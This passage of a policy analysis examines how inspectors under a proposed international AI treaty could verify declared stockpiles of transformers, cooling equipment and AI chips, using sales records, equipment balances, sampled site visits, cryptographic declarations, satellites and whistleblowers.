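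The objection is stronger when a rule takes something away. The Heritage Foundation's proposal would have made the Soviet Union destroy weapons it had moved legally. The draft AI treaty notes that the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows the government to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. Companies would therefore have a strong claim to payment if an agreement forced them to give up spare transformers. A requirement only to report the transformers would still let companies use or sell them.

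Some owners will still find reporting difficult because they have lost their records or promised suppliers to keep prices secret. An agreement could leave out prices and accept "unknown" as an answer if the owner explains why. It could also bar governments from using the information for unrelated purposes such as tax investigations, which would give owners less reason to withhold it.

The reference date should already have passed when governments first propose it. Announcing a date in advance would encourage a rush to buy, as happened in Europe with refrigerants, even though it would seem fairer. If governments announced in early 2027 that purchases would count from 2029, a party able to skip the queue could order and receive all of the example site's electrical equipment before then.

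Even without a treaty, governments could prepare for an early date by asking manufacturers and dealers to keep their existing sales records. The draft AI treaty also describes a stage before any binding limits in which the United States and China would confidentially report the location and capacity of their data centers to each other every year. If they included stored transformers and undelivered orders in those reports, later negotiators would have dated figures to compare with a declaration, as NATO did in 1990.

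## Checking declared equipment against records and sites

Inspectors would start with the paperwork. Searching sales records costs much less than visiting warehouses, and it helps inspectors decide which warehouses to visit.

### Who holds the records

| Record | What it shows | Who controls it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers' order books and test reports | Buyer, capacity, serial number, order and delivery dates | The manufacturer | The buyer may later move or resell the equipment |
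| Customs entries | Value, origin and importer of each shipment | The exporting and importing governments | Broad product codes, and nothing about domestic sales |
| Utility connection files | Location, size and start date of a large new load | The local utility | Nothing about stored equipment or sites with their own power plants |
| Company accounts | Spending on equipment, deposits paid, unused stock | The company and its auditors | Mostly totals, not individual items |

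Manufacturers' records are the most useful because they identify individual units. Factories test each large transformer before shipping it, and the test report gives the serial number and the measured results.

The US government has already collected some of this information. During a trade investigation that began in 2020, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed the transformer and electrical steel industry about production, inventory, suppliers and customers. The public comments in its report, Bureau of Industry and Security (2021), suggest that manufacturers need clear instructions and time. A trade association said it was unsure which products and tariff codes the investigation covered, and the manufacturer ABB said it needed at least 60 days to gather and analyze its data. A 45-day deadline for manufacturers would therefore be tight unless governments published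 the forms and product codes well in advance.

The United States imports most of its large transformers, so many records of American purchases are abroad. Inspectors would need help from governments such as South Korea's and Mexico's to get those records, but an American buyer could not easily alter them.

Customs data are hard to use because the international code for the largest oil-filled transformers covers everything above 10 MVA, which puts a solar farm's transformer in the same class as one that supplies a city. Importers can also switch to products outside the code. A US steel tariff, for example, did not cover transformer cores and core parts, and several Ohio officials told the Commerce Department that imports of these from Canada and Mexico rose by 105 percent between 2016 and 2019. An equipment agreement should therefore count partly built transformers too.

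Whistleblowers can fill some of the gaps. Baker and colleagues list suppliers' staff and a project's finance, procurement and legal staff among those likely to know about a hidden data center. They suggest paying whistleblowers only when other evidence confirms what they report, which discourages false accusations.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes giving each country's own authorities complete chip sales records for the previous few years and letting international inspectors check samples. It argues that even secret government projects probably bought their chips through traceable channels. The same approach should work for large coolant distribution units and for large transformers that cross a border. It would work less well where a government can buy from a domestic factory it controls.

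Checking records would be harder for small transformers. The US market for distribution transformers had 34 manufacturers in 2024 and received about 1.5 million units in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most of these units are far too small for a data center, so inspectors should request records only for units of 1 MVA or more.

### Working the equipment balance

An equipment balance compares a country's records with its declaration:

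unexplained remainder = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements − declared holdings

Each term has an error. If the errors are independent, they combine as

error in the remainder = √(sum of the squared errors in the terms).

The table shows two worked examples, one for large US transformers over five years and one for large coolant distribution units in a country with about a tenth of the world's supply. In both, the party has left one example site's equipment out of its declaration.

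| Term | Large transformers | Error | Large coolant distribution units | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 15,000 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Production | 600 | 6 | 700 | 7 |
| Imports | 2,400 | 48 | 500 | 10 |
| Exports | 50 | 5 | 100 | 10 |
| Retirements | 1,850 | 93 | 30 | 2 |
| Declared holdings | 16,097 | 80 | 988 | 5 |
| Unexplained remainder | 3 | 200 | 82 | 17 |

The transformer figures use the middle of the earlier estimates for the fleet and for deliveries, with 80 percent of deliveries imported. The transformer exports, the breakdown of the coolant distribution units and all the errors are assumptions. Each error is one standard deviation, a typical distance between an estimate and the true value. The errors are 1 percent for opening stock and production, 2 percent for imports, 10 percent for exports, 5 percent for retirements and 0.5 percent for declared holdings.

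The balance has an error of 200 transformers, so it cannot reveal that three are missing. Even that error is optimistic, because it assumes the opening stock is known to within 1 percent, while estimates range from 11,000 to 19,000. Reliamag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet* traces the official figures for the average age of large US transformers to estimates made between 2011 and 2014, so even basic facts about the fleet are out of date.

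Using the owners' registers for the opening stock would reduce the error, but a transformer that was missing from the registers five years ago and is missing from the declaration now would not affect the remainder.

The balance for coolant distribution units works much better because units this large are so new that the opening stock is zero. The 82 missing units are nearly five times the error, but the balance would not detect a site that didn't use them.

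### What nuclear inspectors do with the remainder

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the same kind of balance for uranium and plutonium. It calls the remainder "material unaccounted for" and compares it with the expected measurement error. That error is 0.2 percent at uranium enrichment plants, 1 percent at plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, and 25 percent at separate waste stores. Inspectors typically treat a remainder as significant only if it is more than two or three standard deviations from zero.

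A small percentage error in accounts can hide a large quantity of material. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) considers a plant that processes 800 tonnes of used fuel a year with a 1 percent error. For its accounts to have a 95 percent chance of revealing a loss, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the loss would have to be at least 246 kg of plutonium, enough for about 30 bombs.

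A loss must be about 3.3 standard deviations to meet both conditions. In the examples above, that is 660 large transformers, enough for 220 example sites. For coolant distribution units it is 55, fewer than one example site needs.

The IAEA originally aimed to detect the loss of a single bomb's worth of material. It could not do this at large plants, so it adopted a looser goal based on what its instruments could measure. An equipment agreement should publish the smallest stockpile its balance can detect, so that governments don't mistake a clean result for proof that no stockpile exists.

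Transformers are easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them. Where a site holds only separate, countable items, the IAEA expects the remainder to be zero and investigates any difference as a possible mistake or something more serious. Inspectors could therefore match serial numbers as well as totals. In the example, manufacturers delivered 3,000 large transformers to US buyers over five years. If clerical errors left 1 percent of them without a match in the declaration, inspectors would have to trace those 30 transformers plus the three hidden ones. For each, they would know the manufacturer, buyer and delivery date.

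The IAEA also matches each shipment with a receipt, including across borders, and sends governments a statement of the results twice a year. The same routine would suit transformers, which may spend months between the factory and their final site.

Inspectors should check reports of retired equipment with particular care. The IAEA warns that a party can use unverified entries for waste and losses to make its accounts balance. An owner who reports scrapping a large transformer should therefore have to provide the nameplate and a receipt from the scrapyard, and inspectors should watch some of the dismantling.

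### Choosing which sites to visit

At each site, inspectors would check the equipment against the list. A nameplate gives a transformer's manufacturer, serial number, capacity and voltages. Someone could swap nameplates, so inspectors should repeat some of the factory's electrical tests on a few large transformers. The results differ slightly even between transformers of the same design, so a poor match with the original test report would be a reason to look more closely.

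Inspectors can't visit everywhere, so they would choose some sites at random. The IAEA has a formula for how many items to check in a group of similar items of nuclear material. Applied to sites instead of items, it becomes

visits = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of sites, D is the number with something to find, and β is the acceptable chance of missing all of them. The table applies this to a country with 300 storage sites.

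| Sites with undeclared equipment | Chance that 60 visits find at least one | Visits for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 285 |
| 3 | 49% | 190 |
| 10 | 90% | 78 |

A party that keeps its whole stockpile in one place is therefore the hardest to catch with random visits. These figures also assume that inspectors recognize undeclared equipment whenever they see it. If they recognized it only 80 percent of the time, the chance of finding at least one of three sites in 60 visits would fall from 49 to 41 percent.

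New START allowed 18 inspections a year. At that rate, 60 visits would take more than three years and 190 would take more than ten. An equipment agreement would need an inspectorate closer in size to the OPCW's, which made 241 industry inspections in 2019.

How much doubt is acceptable can't be calculated. According to War on the Rocks, when American and Soviet negotiators discussed a nuclear test ban, each side based its proposed number of inspections on political rather than technical judgment. They failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed didn't cover underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

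Records can make the same number of visits far more effective. Suppose analysts use unmatched serial numbers, odd customs entries and tips to list 40 suspicious sites, and each of the three sites with undeclared equipment has a 50 percent chance of being on the list. Inspectors visit all 40, then choose 20 of the other 260 at random. Their chance of finding at least one of the three sites rises from 49 percent to about 90 percent. If each of the three had only a 30 percent chance of being on the list, the inspectors' chance would still be 73 percent.

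Some visits should remain random, because a party may learn what attracts inspectors' attention and avoid it. Neither random nor targeted visits can find a warehouse that is not among the 300 declared, so inspectors also need the right to visit an undeclared location when they have evidence about it.

### Ordinary advance buying and suspicious stocks

Inspectors will find plenty of unused equipment, most of it innocent. Several kinds of evidence would help them decide which owners to question.

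| Evidence | Ordinary advance buying | Suspicious stock |
|---|---|---|
| Project | A named site with land, permits or a customer | No site, or a different one each time inspectors ask |
| Specifications | Voltages and capacity that suit the named site | Equipment that suits none of the owner's projects |
| Grid application | A request to the utility for a similar load and date | No request, or one for a much smaller load |
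| Financing | A loan or approved budget that covers the equipment | Payment by a company with no other business |
| Mix of items | A few items with long lead times | Matching transformers, switchgear and cooling for a whole site |
| Later use | Installed or sold within a year or two | Kept for years despite high resale prices |

A matching set deserves the most attention because a utility's spares or a supplier's stock would rarely look like one. The Soviet Union's 1991 promise not to store its withdrawn weapons in complete sets for military formations addressed a similar concern.

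Nobody appears to have measured how often honest buyers would fail such tests, but a rough calculation shows the scale of the problem. Suppose that 20 percent of honest buyers have no named project, 10 percent have equipment that doesn't match their project, 15 percent have made no grid application and 20 percent can't document their financing. If these failings are independent, then out of 1,000 honest buyers

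- about 510 would fail at least one test;
- about 125 would fail at least two;
- about 14 would fail three or more.

If one owner in the country were also hiding a stockpile, and had an 80 percent chance of failing three or more tests, an owner who failed that many would still have only about a 5 percent chance of being the one hiding it. Failing three or more tests is therefore a good reason to ask the owner questions, but it is weak evidence of a violation.

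The true number of honest owners who fail is probably higher, because an owner who fails one test is likely to fail others. A developer without a site has nothing to put in a grid application, and a supplier who builds transformers before finding customers will have neither a site nor an application. Inspectors should judge suppliers by how quickly their stock sells, and utilities by whether their spares fit the transformers they are meant to replace. Passing every test does not prove innocence, because a government could use a genuine data center project as cover for extra equipment. Inspectors would still need to check that the equipment reached the named site.

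False alarms also do harm. Kuperman and colleagues report that when nuclear plants have too many false alarms, operators may ignore them or even switch off the detection system. An agreement could reduce this risk by having inspectors respond in stages. They would ask the owner for documents, then visit if the answer was inadequate, and refer the case to the other governments only if they still could not account for particular units.

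### Records that a government controls

The hardest case is when a government buys from a factory it can direct. It could tell the factory to leave three transformers out of its order book. No customs record would exist, and the buyer and seller would give inspectors the same false account.

Keeping a second, false set of records is risky. Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, argues that the United States and Russia have strong reasons to keep their warhead databases accurate. False entries could lead them to lose track of a weapon, and foreign intelligence might notice the inconsistencies. The argument is weaker for transformers, because losing track of one would be embarrassing but not dangerous. But a factory still needs accurate records to order materials, pay workers and honor warranties, so a false order book may contradict its other files.

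Inspectors could compare the order book with the factory's test laboratory log, its purchases of electrical steel and the records of the hauliers who move large transformers. The test log is probably the most useful because it should have an entry for every unit. Steel purchases are a less precise check. If a factory builds 200 similar transformers a year, three extra would use only 1.5 percent more steel, and ordinary waste could account for that.

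Once an agreement is in force, inspectors could also count large transformers as they leave the factory, as they did with mobile missiles under START. They could not count past production this way, so a government that controls its suppliers will always have some room to hide earlier purchases. The best evidence of those purchases may come from foreign intelligence, former employees or foreign makers of components.

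Honest record-keepers also lose files. Chip records have large gaps even though few companies make chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million AI chips to a particular company. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. If transformer records had similar gaps and the gaps were random, the chance that all three of the example site's large transformers were missing from the records would be only about 1 percent. But a party hiding a stockpile would make sure that all three were missing. Inspectors should therefore treat a missing year of records at one factory as a reason to seek copies from customers, lenders and insurers.

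### Protecting trade secrets

Companies will resist giving inspectors this much information, because an order book reveals a manufacturer's customers and a developer's plans. In 2004, IAEA inspectors found large parts of Brazil's Resende enrichment plant behind walls and coverings, which Brazil said protected commercial secrets. The two sides agreed on access later that year. Inspectors checking transformers could let an owner cover nearby equipment, as long as they could read every nameplate and check that nothing large was hidden.

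Legal rules can also help protect industrial secrets. The IAEA's founding statute, quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, forbids staff to disclose any such secrets they learn in their work.

A party could also submit its whole declaration in a form that nobody else can read until later. Philippe, Glaser and Felten propose this for North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, because North Korea fears that a full list of its nuclear sites would become a list of targets. Their method uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string, or find a different file that gives the same string.

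It would work roughly as follows:

1. The party writes a separate entry for each location and adds a random number, so that nobody can identify a short entry by guessing.
2. It calculates a hash of each entry, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes them again, and continues until only one hash remains.
3. It gives that final hash to the other governments, which commits it to the whole declaration.
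4. Before an inspection, it reveals the entry for one site and the few hashes needed to recalculate the final one. If the result matches, the entry was in the original declaration.

Inspectors can therefore check one site without learning about the others. They can also name a location and require the party to prove whether it was in the declaration. This requires an entry for every location, even empty ones. North Korea would need 151,200 entries on a grid of one-minute squares, and about 544 million at the one-second precision that stored equipment needs. A larger country would need one of the more compact methods that Philippe and colleagues mention.

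It may be better to organize an equipment declaration by serial number. If a foreign manufacturer's records showed that it had delivered a particular transformer, inspectors could ask the party to prove that its declaration included that transformer. The party could not add it afterward without changing the final hash. Honest corrections would go into a new declaration linked to the old one, so inspectors could see what had changed and when.

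Perry describes a more advanced system in which each warhead has an encrypted "passport" that records every move and change of status. A government can prove that each update follows the treaty's rules without revealing the update's contents. Researchers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. A version for transformers could let a government prove that a unit had moved only between declared sites without revealing which ones.

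Encryption prevents a party from changing its declaration unnoticed, but it doesn't ensure that the original entries are true. Inspectors would still have to open enough entries and visit enough sites to find out whether the party had left anything out. If the party chose every entry to be opened, it could show only the accurate ones, so inspectors should choose at least some themselves.

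## What a stockpile does not provide

A party that hid all of the example site's electrical and cooling equipment from inspectors would still need chips, electricity, a building, and people to install and run everything. Each of these leaves its own evidence, and acting before an agreement removes only some of it.

| What the site still needs | Evidence it leaves | Whether acting early removes the evidence |
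|---|---|---|
| Chips | Makers' sales records, customs entries, checks by the chip maker | Partly: tracking of new chips would miss them, but past sales records remain |
| Electricity | Utility applications, meter readings, fuel deliveries | No, because the site uses power for as long as it runs |
| A building | Permits and satellite images | Partly: construction could finish early, but the building stays visible |
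| Installers | Contracts, and workers who know about the site | Only if they finish before monitoring starts |
| Operators | Payroll, and staff who know about the project | No |

### Why a stockpile of chips would matter more

A site can do no more computing than its scarcest input allows:

usable computing = the smallest of the amounts that its chips, power supply and cooling can each support.

A stockpile of 164 MVA of transformers provides no computing power without chips. A party that has 100,000 H100s but no transformers could buy building-level transformers in small lots, borrow a utility's spares, or take over a factory that already has a large power supply. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 MW, and point out that the US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors that can each produce tens of megawatts or more.

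Advanced chips have no comparable alternative sources. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If an agreement tracked every new chip from these factories, a party with a stockpile of transformers would have little to connect them to unless it had also stockpiled chips, the hardest input to replace.

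Chips are also easy to store. The example site's 100,000 H100s come in 12,500 servers, which would fit in an ordinary warehouse. The chips would cost about $2.5 billion at the price assumed earlier, roughly 30 times as much as the electrical and cooling equipment, so a chip stockpile is harder to buy without being noticed.

A chip's speed stays the same in storage, but better training methods let it achieve more with the same number of operations. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that these methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, 100,000 H100s kept for two years could train a model that would have needed 900,000 when the party bought them. An agreement that restricted AI research would slow this improvement, though perhaps not stop it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of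 the innovations behind two leading models with fewer than eight H100-equivalents.

### How many chips have no known owner

Epoch AI could not match 4.5 million of 20.2 million AI chips to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million with no known owner. They use that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. If those million chips were all H100s, they could fill ten example sites.

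Most of these chips are probably in ordinary use. Epoch AI lists small cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses and research laboratories among the owners it groups as "Other". The size of that group is uncertain. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected its failure to subtract Oracle's chips from the group, which had inflated it by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of the world total. That error was about as large as the remainder that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unexplained. The counts also rest on estimated sales figures. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of these figures could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and they do not subtract retired chips.

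Epoch AI does not appear to have published a newer count of chips by owner, but its *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The 5 percent figure implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026 if it grew at the same rate. If 5 percent of that had no known owner, it would amount to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or 25 example sites.

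A chip's owner can be known when its location is not, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not cover location. For example, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, cites press reports that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes reporting that these imports contained at least 136,000 chips, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 equal about 111,000 H100-equivalents, more than the example site needs. Nobody has proved where they went, and Epoch AI's model allows that none may have reached China. But a count by owner would have listed all of them as traced, so the million chips without a known owner are not a firm upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

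### What smuggling reveals about chip records

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls. Its 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One method starts with alleged cases, which total almost 300,000, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling to reach about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each seems to sell, which gives about 700,000.

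The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Nobody has measured this rate for chips. Epoch AI assumes it is between 10 and 80 percent, with a middle value of 25 percent that draws on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud.

An agreement might account for chips better than export controls do. Selling these chips is legal inside China, and a Chinese government that joined an agreement would have to declare them and could demand records from its dealers. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips left the makers' records within a few years, despite US government efforts to prevent it. A post for MIRI, the research institute where Scher works, gives a guess that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape an agreement, including chips that owners hid beforehand. According to the post, this number should fall as chips wear out, but chips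 in storage presumably last longer than chips in use.

Chip records can still reveal much smaller gaps than transformer records can. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents are about a third of China's total, which would put the total at about 2 million and the example site at 5 percent of it. The United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, so the site would be about 0.7 percent of the US total. The site's transformers would be less than 0.01 percent of the total in either country. Chip records could therefore have about 100 times as large an error as transformer records and still reveal the site.

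Buying early does not erase these records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in customs data from 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI published that comparison in September 2026, well after many of the servers had moved. Large orders can also attract attention when they are placed. According to a report that Epoch AI quotes, an order of about 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company was big enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia. The example site needs more than 40 times as many chips. Its buyer would also be competing for scarce supply in 2026, when chip production was a binding constraint on new computing capacity, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026).

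A government with its own chip makers has more room to hide purchases. Epoch AI reports that Huawei is already supplementing Chinese-made memory with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, but if Nvidia produced 10 million H100-equivalents in a year, even 3 percent of that would be enough for three example sites. Inspectors would need the factory's production records as well as its sales records, for the same reason as with transformers.

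### Electricity

The example site uses up to 156 MW, and its owner cannot buy that power ahead of time. The owner could buy generators, but they need fuel. Gas generators running at 40 percent efficiency would burn about 900,000 cubic meters of gas a day to supply the full load, which in practice requires a pipeline.

If the site uses the grid instead, the utility will see a large load that barely changes between day and night, but other customers have similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which probably misses many in China. They add that smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run continuously, as do 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Inspectors can therefore learn from utility records that a site uses a lot of power, but not that it is training AI models.

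Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid generation a fairly easy way to avoid utility records at any scale. Their view seems more convincing for a 1 MW site, which could run on a few generators, than for a site that needs its own pipeline.

### What satellites can find

Satellites identify data centers mainly by their cooling equipment. This equipment becomes less distinctive as sites get smaller, as Koopmanschap and Barten show.

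| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual for a building of about 2,000 square meters |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Common on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small packaged units | Similar units serve 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A small building with a row of cooling towers therefore stands out.

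The 10 MW limit comes from one test of a classifier Joshua Clymer built to decide whether a satellite image contains a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to measure a detection rate. A classifier that finds half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. The classifier may also miss some large sites. If the sample contained 20 of them, it could have found them all and still have a true miss rate as high as 14 percent. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test does not show exactly where detection starts to fail.

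Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also warn that the test covered sites nobody was trying to hide. Because a site could be concealed, they would not rule out an undetected one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* similarly judges that sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and expects governments could locate large data centers within days or weeks.

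Other sensors help mainly once inspectors suspect a particular place. Instruments on the ground can pick up vibrations from pumps and fans, even at an underground site, but somebody has to install them nearby. Intercepting internet traffic is less promising because most of the data exchanged during training stays inside the data center.

Buying transformers early does not change how the finished site looks from above. It may indirectly help conceal the site, because a party that is not waiting for deliveries has more freedom to choose a building and decide when to do the construction.

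### Installers and operators

Electricians, pipefitters and technicians have to assemble the site, and a project of this size also needs people to run it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors on the company's list for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out most construction, maintenance and supplier staff.

A larger staff makes it more likely that someone will disclose the project. If each person independently had a 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one disclosure would be 94 percent with a staff of 287 and 26 percent with a staff of 30. Real disclosures are not independent, because a government would choose loyal people and watch them closely. Paying whistleblowers could raise the chance that someone comes forward. Scher points to a US program that gives whistleblowers on financial crime 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected,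 and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

This evidence may weaken as AI systems take over more AI research. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. A hidden project might then need few researchers, though it would still need people to build and maintain the site.

### Tracking chips or looking for data centers

Scher and Thiergart argue in an appendix that governments should concentrate on tracking chips, for three reasons.

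**Small sites can work together.** A government could train a model across 20 sites with 5,000 chips each instead of at one site with 100,000. Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes and below the limit in Clymer's test. Scher and Thiergart think a government determined to cheat could afford this even if training cost 30 percent more.

Splitting the site would also help a stockpiler. Each small site would need about 8 MVA, or three building-level transformers, and could probably draw power from the local utility at an intermediate voltage. The party would need about 60 building-level transformers in all, slightly more than for one large site, but none of the 100 MVA units that take longest to obtain.

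Most data centers do little or no AI work, and inspecting them all would be intrusive, especially where they run secret government networks. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power went to uses other than AI. This objection is somewhat weaker now, since Gartner puts AI servers' share of that power at 31 percent.

**Few factories make AI chips.** Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20, so monitoring new production is comparatively easy.

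This last reason does not apply to chips that left the factory before monitoring began. A party could have stockpiled those too, and inspectors would have to rely on old sales records or find the site itself. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data center construction, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable against a government trying to cheat.

Baker and colleagues also give priority to AI chips. Their system accounts for the use of chips because electricity and other inputs have too many other uses. But they expect more from weak checks, because evading one can expose a party to a stronger one. Building underground to avoid satellites, for example, would probably cost more and involve more people who might talk.

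That argument applies less well to transformers, because buying them early is normal. Baker and colleagues also note that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, since a violator can choose which part to evade. Perfect records of transformer purchases would not catch a party that misused chips at a declared site.

### What losing one signal costs

The value of procurement monitoring depends on what other evidence is available. Suppose that procurement monitoring has a 20 percent chance of revealing a hidden site, chip records 50 percent, satellites and power records 40 percent, and people 30 percent. These numbers are invented. If the four are independent, the site escapes only if all of them fail, so

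chance of detection = 1 − (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 83 percent.

An equipment stockpile that defeated procurement monitoring would remove the 0.8 and lower the result to 79 percent.

In practice the signals would often fail together, because a government that is good at hiding chips is probably good at hiding staff and buildings too. Suppose half of hidden projects are careless and half are careful. The four signals, in the same order, have chances of 35, 80, 70 and 50 percent of detecting a careless project, and 5, 20, 10 and 10 percent of detecting a careful one. Each signal's average is the same as before, but the combined chance of detection is lower.

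| Evidence available | Detection if signals are independent | Detection if they tend to fail together |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 83% | 68% |
| No procurement monitoring | 79% | 66% |
| No chip records | 66% | 57% |
| Neither | 58% | 52% |

Losing procurement monitoring lowers the chance of detection by only two to four percentage points, while assuming the signals are independent, when they tend to fail together, overstates that chance by 15 points. A careful project is harder to detect than average, and all four signals together would catch it only 38 percent of the time, or 35 percent without procurement monitoring.

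Dependence between signals can also help inspectors, as Baker and colleagues suggest. If buying early involved more people and so raised the chance of a disclosure from 30 to 40 percent, detection in the independent case would rise from 79 to 82 percent.

More worryingly, the same early planning could defeat two signals at once. A party that had time to stockpile transformers may also have had time to stockpile chips, and detection would then fall from 83 to 58 percent in the independent case. Inspectors who find undeclared transformers should therefore check whether the same buyer, or a connected company, has bought chips.
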